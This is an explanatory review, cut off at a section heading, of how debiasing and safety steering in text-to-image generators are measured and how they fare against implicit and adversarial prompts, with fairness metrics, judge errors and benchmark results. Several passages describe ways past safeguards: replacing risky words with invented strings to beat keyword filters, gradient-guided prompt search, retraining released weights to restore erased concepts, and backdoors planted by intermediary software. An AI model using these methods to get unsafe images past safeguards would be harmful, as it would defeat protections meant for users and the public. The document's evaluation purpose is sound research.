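# Do debiasing and safety steering in image generators hold up against implicit and adversarial prompts?

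## What are debiasing and safety steering, and what could defeat them?

Text-to-image generators are AI models that produce a picture from a written prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported that the company's tools were producing 4 billion images a week.

A short prompt such as "a doctor" leaves out details like gender, age and skin tone, so an image generator fills them in from patterns in its training images. The results are often skewed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that, for prompts describing one person without specifying gender, the company's older generator, DALL·E 3, drew men 86% of the time, and the 4o generator, which replaced it as ChatGPT's default, drew men 79% of the time. Training images from the internet also include nudity and gore, so a generator can produce pictures that its developer forbids.

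Debiasing is any change meant to alter the mix of genders, skin tones, ages or other groups shown when the prompt doesn't specify them. Safety steering pushes the image away from unsafe content by changing the model's internal values while it generates the image. Developers also use concept erasure, which edits a model's weights (its learned parameters) so that it no longer draws a chosen concept when asked. They also use safety filters, which are separate checks that block a prompt before generation or an image after it.

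Developers tune such changes on some set of prompts, but users of the released model type different ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define robustness as consistent performance under "small" changes to the input. That definition covers a typo or a synonym, but not three added sentences of scenery or an attacker's prompt that looks nothing like the ones the developer had in mind.

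### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most published tests use diffusion models, and *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) still describes diffusion as the dominant approach to text-to-image generation. Training starts from real images. The training program adds random noise to an image, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot, and a neural network has to predict that noise from the spoiled picture. The penalty is the squared difference between the true noise $\epsilon$ and the network's estimate $\epsilon_\theta$, averaged over many examples:

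$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image at noise level $t$, and $c$ represents the prompt. To make a new image, the software starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, a sampling rule removes part of it, and these two steps repeat until the image is clean.

Each pass through the network takes time, and Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, cite a range of 25 to 1,000 passes for one earlier model. To reduce that time, their model works on compressed images instead of pixels. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, turns each picture into a much smaller array of numbers called a latent. The model denoises the latent, and a decoder converts the result back into a picture. Most of the papers that Zhang and colleagues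 surveyed test Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator that grew out of this design, so much of the evidence on robustness comes from one family of models.

A separate network called a text encoder turns the prompt into a prompt embedding, which has one list of numbers for each word or word fragment. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) explains that Stable Diffusion typically uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. In CLIP's encoder, the list for each word also reflects the words before it, but not the words after it. In "a tired doctor", the word "tired" changes the list for "doctor". Context added after "a doctor" leaves the lists for those two words unchanged, but it adds new lists that partly reflect "doctor" and also guide the image.

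The embedding reaches the picture through cross-attention, a calculation inside the denoising network:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each small region of the latent has a query (a row of $Q$), and each word has a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The product $QK^T$ scores how well every region matches every word, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns each region's scores into weights that add up to one. The region then receives the weighted average of the words' values. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) plotted these weights for a picture of a bear and a bird, with one map of the image for each word.

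*From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a survey of image generators, describes this matching as a "soft alignment". The word "doctor" can affect the face, the coat and the room behind, each to a different degree, and so can every other word in the prompt. If a developer changes the effect of one word, the others can therefore still bring in the same content.

The last ingredient is classifier-free guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. An earlier technique needed a second network, an image classifier, to pull the picture toward the right label, and *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) names the cost of training that classifier as a main reason for the change. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of it. During training they randomly replaced the label with an empty one, so that a single network learned to predict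 noise both with and without a condition. At each denoising step they combined the two predictions:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

The same expression is easier to read as $\epsilon_\theta(z,c) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z)]$. The term in brackets is the change the prompt makes to the prediction, and $w$ amplifies it. If the prompt moves some number in the prediction from 0.1 to 0.3, then with $w = 2$ the guided value is $0.3 + 2(0.3 - 0.1) = 0.7$.

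Ho and Salimans found that a larger guidance weight $w$ improves individual images but makes them less varied. They measured this on categories such as dog breeds, not on groups of people, but a setting that sharpens portraits may well also narrow the range of people who appear in them. Safety researchers can also add a term to the guidance formula to push the prediction away from an unwanted concept.

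### Generators inside chat models

Some newer generators produce an image as a sequence of small pieces, each predicted from the ones before, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI describes 4o image generation as an autoregressive model of this kind inside ChatGPT. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) divides models that handle both text and images into three types: those that are autoregressive throughout, those that use one network for both but produce the image by diffusion, and those in which a language model passes its internal state to a separate diffusion model. Outsiders often cannot tell which type they are testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0, released in April 2026, uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture.

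The more important difference for robustness may be what counts as the prompt. The 4o generator also uses the preceding conversation and uploaded images, according to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" in which the system can search the web and reason about a basic request before generating the image. The final instructions may then contain much that the user never typed, including details about the people in the image.

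### Where an intervention can act

A request passes through several stages on its way to becoming a picture, and developers have intervened at all of them.

| Place | Debiasing | Safety | Remains if a stranger runs the released weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Add a group term to a share of requests | Reword or drop a risky phrase | No |
| Prompt embedding | Shift the numbers toward a group the model rarely draws | Shift the numbers away from an unsafe concept | No |
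| Weights | Retrain on a more even set of images | Erase a concept | Yes |
| Denoising steps | Adjust internal activations toward a target mix | Push the noise estimate away from unsafe content | No |
| Filters | Little use | Block the prompt beforehand or the image afterwards | No |

Filters on finished images do little for debiasing because they check one image at a time, and a lopsided mix is visible only across many images. Checking each image is enough to stop an unsafe one, whatever words produced it.

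Commercial services combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists a language model that checks requests against policy before they reach the image generator, then a second model that monitors the input text and images and the output image. A prompt that gets past one layer still has to get past the rest. Researchers who test a single method on Stable Diffusion usually test it without other layers, so a high failure rate there does not carry over directly to a product.

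### Three kinds of prompt

An underspecified prompt, such as the standard example "a doctor", leaves open an attribute that the image must show. Such a prompt tests little beyond the model's default for that attribute, and developers usually tune debiasing on prompts of about that length.

Implicit prompts lead to an attribute, or to unsafe content, without naming it. For example, "a doctor who restores old motorcycles" doesn't specify the doctor's gender. But if motorcycles mostly appear beside men in the training images, mentioning them may make the generator produce more men and undo a correction that worked for "a doctor" alone. A phrase with this effect is an implicit bias trigger. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) studies a similar problem for safety, in which concepts that are harmless individually produce an unsafe image when combined.

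Image generators should follow some of a prompt's implications, however. OpenAI also tests "the founding fathers", which names no race or gender, and counts variety in either as an error because both are historically known. Test designers have to decide, without a formula, which associations are stereotypes and which are part of the meaning.

An adversarial prompt is one that someone writes, or finds by computer search, to defeat an intervention. If a developer has erased cats from a model, any wording devised to produce a cat anyway is adversarial, whether it is a clever description or a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader. It differs from an implicit prompt in its purpose, and the same sentence could appear in both kinds of test. Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, separates the two problems for models in general, distinguishing harmful output in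 ordinary use from harmful output under attack. Test results for the two should also be kept separate. OpenAI warns that results on its deliberately difficult prompts do not show how often such prompts arise in real use.

### A shifted mix and a single bad image

The starting noise differs from one run to the next, so the same prompt can produce many different pictures. Zhang and colleagues formally describe a text-to-image model as mapping each prompt to a probability distribution over images. Debiasing is an attempt to change that distribution, so checking whether it worked requires many images.

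One picture of a male doctor is not evidence of bias, but twenty in a row from the same prompt would be strong evidence, because a model that drew men and women with equal probability would produce twenty men about once in a million batches. OpenAI generated twenty pictures per prompt and counted the prompts for which more than one gender appeared. This happened for 35% of prompts about a single person with DALL·E 3 and 46% with 4o, so with each model, all twenty pictures showed the same gender for more than half of these prompts.

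Averages over many prompts can hide this. A model that draws every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman has an even gender split across the two prompts. A debiased model can fail in a similar way, producing an even mix for "a doctor" but nine men in ten when the prompt also mentions motorcycles, even though no single image is wrong on its own.

A safety intervention can fail by producing a single unsafe image. If 1 in 100 attempts gets an unsafe image past a safeguard, and attempts are independent, a user who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, because some prompts almost never produce an unsafe image while others often do, and a persistent user can find out which. An error rate too small to matter when measuring the mix of groups in a set of images can therefore be serious in a safeguard.

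### Who is trying, and with what access

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, what they can see and change, and what resources they have. Without one, a claim that a safeguard is robust has no definite meaning. Most of the research falls into four cases, the first of which involves no attacker.

Ordinary users want a picture and have no ill intent. They control only the wording of the prompt and make a handful of attempts. Failures that affect them deserve attention first, because most people who use these tools are ordinary users. They may never notice that a generator's output is skewed, since they see only a few pictures.

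Some users can only query the system, which researchers call black-box access. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* audits even freely downloadable generators this way, submitting prompts through the normal interface and collecting the images without using weights, gradients or internal safety thresholds. An attacker with this access can still learn from refusals and try again. The operator can respond by charging for each image, watching for patterns and closing accounts. OpenAI reports closing accounts in some cases of biological misuse.

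An attacker who can read a model's weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to search for adversarial prompts much more efficiently. *OPSD-Erase* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, points out that anyone who runs a released model on their own computer can also leave out the filters and the guidance applied during generation, so the developer has to rely on edits to the weights. The paper considers only attackers who work through prompts and excludes those who retrain the model, on the ground that retraining can in principle bring an erased concept back. Claims about robust erasure often carry that limit, which is a large one for a model that anybody can download and modify.

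The remaining case is an attack on the user by someone who controls part of the software between user and model, such as the maker of an app, a service that rewrites prompts, or the supplier of a text encoder. The attacker can add words that the user never sees, or plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that a particular input triggers. This is the most plausible attack on debiasing, because a person who wants a picture of a male doctor can simply ask for one, but someone who wants to change the doctors in other people's pictures has to control some of that software.

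## How is robustness to prompts measured?

To measure robustness, researchers score an image generator on the kind of prompts its developer tuned it for, score it again on less familiar prompts, and compare the results. Each score depends on the formula, the number of images, the program that labels them, and the list of prompts. Papers differ on all of these, so scores with the same name are often not comparable.

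### Scoring the mix of people

Every fairness measure starts from group frequency, the share of images that show each group. Researchers generate a batch of images from one prompt, use a classifier to assign each image to a group, and count the images in each group. If 14 of 20 images of "a doctor" show men, the frequencies are 0.7 and 0.3.

Many debiasing papers turn these frequencies into a fairness discrepancy (FD), the distance between the observed mix and a target mix. The target is usually equal shares, although *FairGen* (2024) accepts any mix the user chooses. d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, use the Euclidean distance, which for two groups simplifies to

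$$FD = \sqrt{2}\,\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $p$ is the share of one group. The doctors score 0.28. *Debiasing Diffusion Model* (2025) gives the same name to the plain difference in shares, which would be 0.20 for the same pictures.

The scale also changes with the number of groups. The Euclidean version reaches its maximum when every image shows the same group, and that maximum is 0.71 with two groups, 0.82 with three and 0.87 with four. In the comparison by d'Audiffret and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 without debiasing scores 0.564 on gender (two groups) and 0.558 on race (four groups). Relative to the maximum, gender is more skewed than race (80% versus 64%), even though the raw scores are nearly equal.

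Papers also differ in how they use the classifier's output. Suppose all the images show men and the classifier gives each one an 80% probability of being male. Counting its best guesses gives 100% men and an FD of 0.71, while averaging its probabilities gives 80% men and an FD of 0.42. Averaging makes a skewed generator look fairer when the classifier is unsure. d'Audiffret and colleagues count best guesses for generators trained only on faces, but average probabilities for Stable Diffusion, to match earlier work.

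The abbreviation FD does not always refer to the same metric. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) uses it for feature distance, which measures how much each debiased image differs from the one the original model makes with the same prompt and starting noise. Lower is better, so a method that changed nothing would get a perfect score.

Normalised Shannon entropy avoids the problem of scale. With $n$ groups and shares $p_i$, it is

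$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

Normalised entropy, $H$, runs from 0, when every image shows the same group, to 1, when all groups appear equally often. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a normalised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. When the target is equal shares, this divergence equals $1 - H$, so a lower score is better.

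| Measure | 14 men, 6 women | Equal mix | One group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 or 1 |
| FD, plain difference | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| FD, Euclidean | 0.28 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.88 | 1 | 0 |
| Normalised KL divergence | 0.12 | 0 | 1 |

Entropy changes little near an even split, so a batch with more than twice as many men as women can still score 0.88 out of a maximum of 1.

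OpenAI's count of prompts that yield more than one group depends heavily on batch size, which was 20 images. A prompt that produces a man in 95% of images will produce at least one woman in 64% of batches of 20 and in 99% of batches of 100. A high score therefore shows that a second group sometimes appears, but the mix may still be unbalanced.

### How many images are enough

Fourteen men in twenty pictures is weak evidence of bias. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying shares that fit the count reasonably well, and a standard formula for it, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

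$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of images and $z$ is 1.96. For 14 men in 20 images, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the generator may draw men half the time or five times out of six. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) uses 500 images per prompt, which would narrow the interval for an observed share of 70% to between 66% and 74%.

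Small batches also push FD upward. A perfectly balanced generator will rarely produce exactly ten men in twenty images, and any imbalance raises FD. Such a generator's average Euclidean FD is about 0.12 with 20 images and 0.025 with 500. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove this error. If researchers used 500 images for short prompts and 20 for detailed ones, they would find a loss of fairness even where none existed.

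### Averaging over prompts

An entropy score also depends on whether it is calculated across all prompts together or for each prompt and then averaged. In March 2025, OpenAI reported a 79% share of men for 4o image generation across all prompts for a single person. A 79/21 split has an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27. The two figures are consistent if OpenAI calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. If 79 of every 100 prompts produced only men and the other 21 produced only women, the pooled entropy would still be 0.74, but the average would be zero.

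The model was not far from that extreme. More than half of the prompts produced images of only one gender and so had an entropy of zero. The 46% that varied must therefore have averaged about 0.59, roughly the entropy of 17 pictures of one gender and 3 of the other. For DALL·E 3, the pooled split of 86% to 14% has an entropy of 0.58, but OpenAI reports an average of 0.17 across prompts. By the same reasoning, the prompts that varied produced splits of about 18 to 2.

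OpenAI published the same measures for race and skin tone, and for prompts that ask for several people, such as three construction workers. Each cell lists the value for DALL·E 3 first, then the value for 4o image generation.

| Attribute and prompts | Share of the most common group | Entropy | Prompts with more than one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, one person | 86% → 79% (men) | 0.17 → 0.27 | 35% → 46% |
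| Gender, several people | 61% → 56% (men) | 0.82 → 0.95 | 95% → 100% |
| Race, one person | 90% → 67% (White) | 0.13 → 0.36 | 52% → 85% |
| Race, several people | 81% → 64% (White) | 0.27 → 0.50 | 80% → 100% |
| Skin tone, one person | 90% → 59% (light) | 0.18 → 0.50 | 61% → 96% |
| Skin tone, several people | 88% → 62% (light) | 0.26 → 0.61 | 89% → 100% |

Every summary score improved, but some groups did not gain. Among pictures of one person, the share showing Black people rose from 0% to 19%, while the share showing East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%. Southeast Asian people and people with very dark skin stayed at 0% in both models, even though 96% of the 4o prompts produced more than one skin tone. A debiasing test therefore needs to report the full distribution alongside any summary score.

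### Scoring unsafe images

For safety, the main measure is attack success rate (ASR). The per-image version divides the number of unsafe images by all the images generated. The per-prompt version counts a prompt as a success if any of several tries produces an unsafe image. If each image has a 50% chance of being unsafe, the per-image rate is 50%, but the per-prompt rate with two tries is 75%. In general, if every try succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

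$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.02$ and 50 tries, this comes to 64%.

Real tries are not independent, since some prompts work far more often than others. Suppose that an average success rate of 2% per try comes from two prompts in every hundred that always work and 98 that never do. Fifty tries with each prompt would still succeed for only 2% of the prompts, whereas the formula for independent tries predicts about 64%. When the tester repeats fixed prompts, differences between them always lower the result below this estimate. An attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal can exceed the estimate, since later tries may have better odds than the first. Researchers therefore have to run the repeated tries rather than calculate the result from a single-try attack success rate.

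Because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, testers also need to measure over-refusal and utility. The over-refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that the system blocks or alters. Utility can be measured with TIFA, in which a model answers questions about whether the image matches its prompt. OpenAI reports both unsafe outputs and over-refusal for 4o image generation, using thousands of conversations that human testers wrote to break it. With only prompt and image filters, 4.5% of results were unsafe and the over-refusal rate was 5.9%. Also allowing the chat model to refuse requests lowered the unsafe share to 2.9% but raised over-refusal to 14.4%.

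On prompts meant to reflect real use, the same full system had an over-refusal rate of 0.7%, because few of those requests were borderline. Its unsafe rate was 6.8%, higher than on the testers' conversations. Both error rates depend on the prompts as well as the safeguard.

### How automated judges work, and where they err

These tests produce too many images for people to check each one, so researchers use a program called a judge to label them. For debiasing, the judge is usually an attribute classifier, a network trained on photographs that people have labelled by gender, age or race. Software first crops the face, then the classifier assigns it to a group. CLIP can also label images, without special training, by comparing each one with captions such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and picking the closer match.

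A classifier that labels single images accurately can still misestimate a group's share of the images. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) compared human labels with classifiers' output on about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. For one prompt, 18.6% of the Stable Diffusion images showed women, but CLIP classified 20.3% as women. That is a relative error of 9%, even though CLIP's accuracy averaged 98.7%. When most images show men, misclassifying even a small fraction of them as women noticeably inflates the count of women.

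The size of this effect is predictable. If $p$ is the true share of women, and $a_w$ and $a_m$ are the classifier's accuracies on women and men, the expected measured share is

$$\hat p = p\,a_w + (1-p)(1-a_m)$$

and solving for $p$ gives a correction:

$$p = \frac{\hat p - (1-a_m)}{a_w + a_m - 1}$$

Human labelers classified 64.2% of one face generator's images as women. A classifier that was 94.7% accurate on women and 98.3% accurate on men put the share at 61.0%, and the correction raised this to 63.8%. Teo and colleagues point out that some earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 2.35% or less, which is smaller than the measurement error they found in a similar set-up.

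The correction works only if the accuracies are right for the images under test. d'Audiffret and colleagues leave race uncorrected because they have no race labels to check their classifier against. In a robustness test, the added context may also change the judge's accuracy. For example, a doctor on a motorcycle may wear a helmet that hides the face and hair, so part of an apparent shift in gender could come from a change in classification errors.

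Judges of unsafe content vary even more. Some nudity detectors look for exposed body parts, while others score the whole image and flag it above some threshold. A stricter threshold flags more of the same images, which raises the measured attack success rate (ASR). Detectors also cover different kinds of content. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested two of them as filters on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One cut the success rate of sexually explicit prompts from 98% to 17%, but that of prompts about weapons and conflict only from 85% to 82%. The other, Q16, let through 83% of the explicit prompts and 37% of those about weapons and conflict. A study that used only one of these detectors as its judge would miss much of the unsafe content that the other finds.

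Vision-language models, which take an image and written instructions and return a text answer, can cover many categories at once. Li and colleagues trained one called ImageGuard and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of images it should flag that it does flag. ImageGuard scored 0.78 on toxic content and 0.88 on privacy in their own test set, but only 0.68 to 0.70 on three outside datasets. An older detector scored 0.94 on its developers' own data and 0.18 on a set of real photographs. The preprint *T2ISafety* (2025) also reports that ImageGuard agreed with human labels more closely than CLIP did by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement due to chance.

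*On the Fairness, Diversity and Reliability of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) notes that the field has no universally accepted evaluation tool, and that models which caption images or answer questions about them may be biased themselves. This bias matters most when the model judging the images shares training data with the generator. If both have learned to associate welding with men, the judge may label a welder of ambiguous gender as male, confirming the stereotype.

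### Reading gender and race from a face

Some objections to attribute classifiers would apply even if the classifiers always agreed with human viewers. Gender identity and ancestry are not visible in a photograph, and a generated person has neither, so a judge can at most estimate how viewers would perceive the figure. Researchers also have to choose the categories. d'Audiffret and colleagues warn that their classifiers may impose fixed ones, including two genders and four races. Li and colleagues use five racial groups, and OpenAI uses seven. Merging East and Southeast Asian people into one group can change a fairness score even when the images stay the same.

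Some developers have prevented their models from making such judgments. Li and colleagues asked the versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini then available to identify the gender, age and race of people in images, and the models always refused. This was one reason the researchers trained ImageGuard.

Using classifiers can still be justified because stereotypes also depend on what viewers perceive. If nearly every picture of a manager looks like a white man, users will see that pattern whatever the figures' "real" identity would be, and the pattern is hard to detect at scale without sorting faces into groups. This argument supports claims about apparent gender or race, but it doesn't justify treating a classifier's output as fact. It also does little for people the categories leave out, such as nonbinary people, who can't appear in a two-gender count. Skin-tone scales avoid inferring ancestry,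 but lighting and image style can affect the result.

### Two large benchmarks

T2ISafety covers fairness, toxicity and privacy in one benchmark. Li and colleagues divided these into 12 tasks and 44 categories, collected about 70,000 prompts and had ten annotators label 68,000 images, largely to train ImageGuard. Generators are tested on 2,669 prompts: 236 neutral descriptions of people, 1,787 about toxic content such as violence, hate or nudity, and 646 about privacy, which includes public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. Results varied widely across 15 openly released models.

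| Measure | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender skew (normalised KL, lower is better) | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 0.002 | Show-o: 0.394 |
| Age skew | Stable Diffusion 1.4: 0.148 | PixArt-α: 0.357 |
| Race skew | Stable Diffusion 3: 0.204 | PixArt-α: 0.833 |
| Safe images, toxicity prompts | SDXL: 83% | Vila-u: 36% |
| Safe images, privacy prompts | Show-o: 74% | Stable Diffusion 3: 34% |

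Race was the most skewed of the three attributes in all 15 models. Newer models were not consistently safer. Stable Diffusion 3 ranked first on race but last on privacy. Li and colleagues also applied four safety interventions to Stable Diffusion 1.5, three that edit its weights and one that steers generation. The share of safe images on toxicity prompts rose from 53% to between 64% and 80%, depending on the intervention.

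The gender score of 0.002 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 corresponds to a split of about 53% to 47%, but it may hide larger imbalances within occupations. For the same model, d'Audiffret and colleagues report an FD of 0.564, averaged over prompts for doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. That corresponds to a typical split near 90% to 10% within each occupation. The prompts and classifiers differ, but pooling male-dominated and female-dominated prompts would produce the same contrast because their imbalances offset each other.

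T2I-RiskyPrompt tests image generators with prompts selected because they produce unsafe images. Zhang and colleagues started with 12,251 prompts, had GPT-4o rewrite them for clarity, and removed near-duplicates. They then generated images with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded prompts that failed to produce the intended content. This left 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, each with a written reason why its image is risky. A small vision-language model receives that reason and checks whether the image contains the described content. It was 91.8% accurate, but it can miss other risks in the same image because it checks only for the one described.

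Each model generates two images per prompt, and the prompt counts as a success if the judge flags either one. Across eight open models, between 77% and 92% of prompts succeeded. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable generators tend to be riskier because they follow harmful instructions more exactly. This explanation is plausible, but the model with the highest rate, Stable Diffusion 3, was also one of the two used to select the prompts, which biased its rate upward.

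They also tested nine interventions on Stable Diffusion 1.4, without any attacker adapting to them. Pornographic prompts succeeded 98% of the time without protection, and between 3% and 88% of the time with an intervention. No intervention did best in every category. The one that held pornographic prompts to 3% still let 40% of prompts about illegal activities succeed.

The two benchmarks give very different results for the same generators. In T2ISafety, 17% of SDXL's images on toxicity prompts were unsafe, against 43% for the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, 82% of prompts produced an unsafe image in at least one of two tries on SDXL, against 79% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so SDXL no longer appeared safer. Allowing two tries explains only part of the gap, because 82% per prompt would still mean about 58% per image if the tries were independent. The rest must come from the choice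 of prompts, the categories and the judge. Attack success rate (ASR) is therefore useful mainly for comparing systems within one benchmark, and even their ranking may not hold on another.

### Fixed lists and adaptive tests

Both benchmarks test every system on a fixed list of prompts. This makes comparisons easy to repeat but tends to overstate robustness, since developers can prepare for known prompts. Zhang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a keyword filter with a word list they had written for the benchmark's risk categories. The average success rate fell from 79% to 12%, because most of the benchmark's prompts used words that the filter blocked. When they ran an attack that replaces the risky words with invented strings, success rose again in many categories.

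A list of prompts also covers only a few of the ways to phrase a request. In Teo and colleagues' hand-labelled images, 22.6% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of "one person" showed women, compared with 54.8% for "a person". A tester who chose "a person" would have called the model nearly balanced. Phrasing also affects the results for debiased models. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) reports men in 49% of images from a human-written list and 76% from prompts found by automated search.

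In an adaptive test, the tester tailors prompts to the particular intervention by trying one, observing the image or refusal, revising the prompt and repeating until the budget runs out. OpenAI's human testers worked this way, but the company later turned their conversations into an automated evaluation. Replaying old attacks shows whether they still work, but not whether the same people could get past the revised system with new ones.

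Adaptive results depend on the tester's skill, access and number of tries. A low ASR after ten attempts is weak evidence that it would stay low after ten thousand, and failure to find a working prompt doesn't prove that none exists. A search guided by a judge also favours any image that the judge scores highly, even if the score is wrong. If a detector mistakes sand dunes for skin, a search for nudity may return pictures of deserts. Researchers can catch such errors by having people, or a different judge, check the images that the search finds.

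## How do debiasing methods change who appears in the images?

A debiasing method has to detect whether a prompt leaves an attribute such as gender open and, if so, produce each group in the right proportion across many images. Every approach, from rewriting the prompt to adjusting the denoising steps, depends on assumptions about what users will type. Most published tests use prompts that fit those assumptions, such as "a photo of a doctor".

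### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest approach is to add a request for fairness to the prompt. *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (Bansal, Yin and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding sentences such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender" to short prompts. Its score for gender imbalance runs from 0, when every profession has equal numbers of men and women, to 1, when each profession has only one gender. When CLIP was used to label gender in the images, the added sentence lowered Stable Diffusion's score from 0.84 to 0.71.

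The instruction's meaning may not explain the change. When people labelled Stable Diffusion's images of doctors and police officers, the gender instruction lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.68, but "if honesty is the best policy" lowered it to 0.53. With only two professions, chance could account for much of this. The gender instruction also made Stable Diffusion draw more women than men as police officers, and the average number of good-quality images per profession fell from 8.5 to 3. Bansal and colleagues don't present the technique as an effective fix. It depends on the text encoder recognising an instruction, but the encoder normally turns every word into content for the picture.

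A language model can follow such an instruction before the generator receives the prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a version of ChatGPT that expands vague requests into detailed prompts. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned the rewriting to specify more varied people when the user had not. (The 86% share of men that OpenAI later measured for DALL·E 3 came from a different set of prompts.)

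The tuned rewriting instructions raised the score on an internal test from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 raised it to 77.1. These scores are meaningful only relative to each other. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0 because of trade-offs that included speed.

Rewriting depends on the language model identifying which people are underspecified and on the generator attaching each description to the right person. Both steps sometimes failed. Early versions added people to scenes that had none. In another test, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. Describing the guitarist as Asian tended to make the violinist Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect.

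### Changing the prompt embedding

Instead of adding a group to the prompt, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, remove gender from its embedding. They encode prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", put the resulting vectors in the columns of a matrix $A$, and multiply every embedding $z$ by

$$P_0 = I - A(A^TA)^{-1}A^T$$

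With a single direction $a$ of length one, this reduces to $P_0z = z - (a^Tz)\,a$, which subtracts the part of $z$ that lies along $a$.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for gender (positive means male) and one for medicine, and "doctor" is $(0.5, 1)$. If the gender direction is exactly $(1, 0)$, the projection gives $(0, 1)$, which removes gender and leaves medicine unchanged. But a few prompts give only a rough estimate of the direction. If the estimate is $(0.8, 0.6)$, its dot product with "doctor" is 1, and the subtraction leaves $(-0.3, 0.4)$. The embedding has lost 60% of its medical content and now leans female.

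To reduce such errors, Chuang and colleagues use pairs of prompts that should match once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". With $n$ such pairs, and $d_k$ for the difference between the two embeddings in pair $k$, the correction multiplies $P_0$ by an inverse matrix:

$$P^* = P_0\,(I + \lambda C)^{-1}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k d_k^T$$

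The inverse shrinks the embedding along the directions in which the pairs differ, and a larger $\lambda$ shrinks it more.

Even when the embedding is perfectly neutral, the gender of the people in the images depends on the denoising network's default, which may be just as skewed. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, measured gender bias as the difference between the shares of men and women, averaged over occupations. The projection raised it from 0.67 to 0.98 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which means that almost every image for a given occupation showed the same gender. On version 2.1, *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* reports that a similar measure improved from 0.85 to 0.43.

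*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) also projects embeddings, but chooses the projection to keep as much other information as possible. Because neutral embeddings can produce androgynous figures, it then adds random noise along the group directions. To debias gender and race together, it treats each combination, such as Asian women, as a separate group.

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) tested FairImagen on SDXL, although FairImagen's developers had built it for a newer model. Across all images, each gender's share was within about 10 percentage points of 50%. Within single professions, the shares were 38 points away from 50% on average, equivalent to a split of 88% to 12%. The overall balance came mostly from professions skewed toward men offsetting professions skewed toward women.

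Developers can also add a few tokens that correspond to no real word to the start of the prompt, and train the tokens' embeddings until the images reach the desired mix. Shen and colleagues found that five such tokens cut gender bias from 0.67 to 0.24. ITI-GEN also uses learned tokens.

Projection relies on gender lying along the same direction in every prompt, and learned tokens rely on one prefix having a similar effect whatever follows it.

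### Editing the weights

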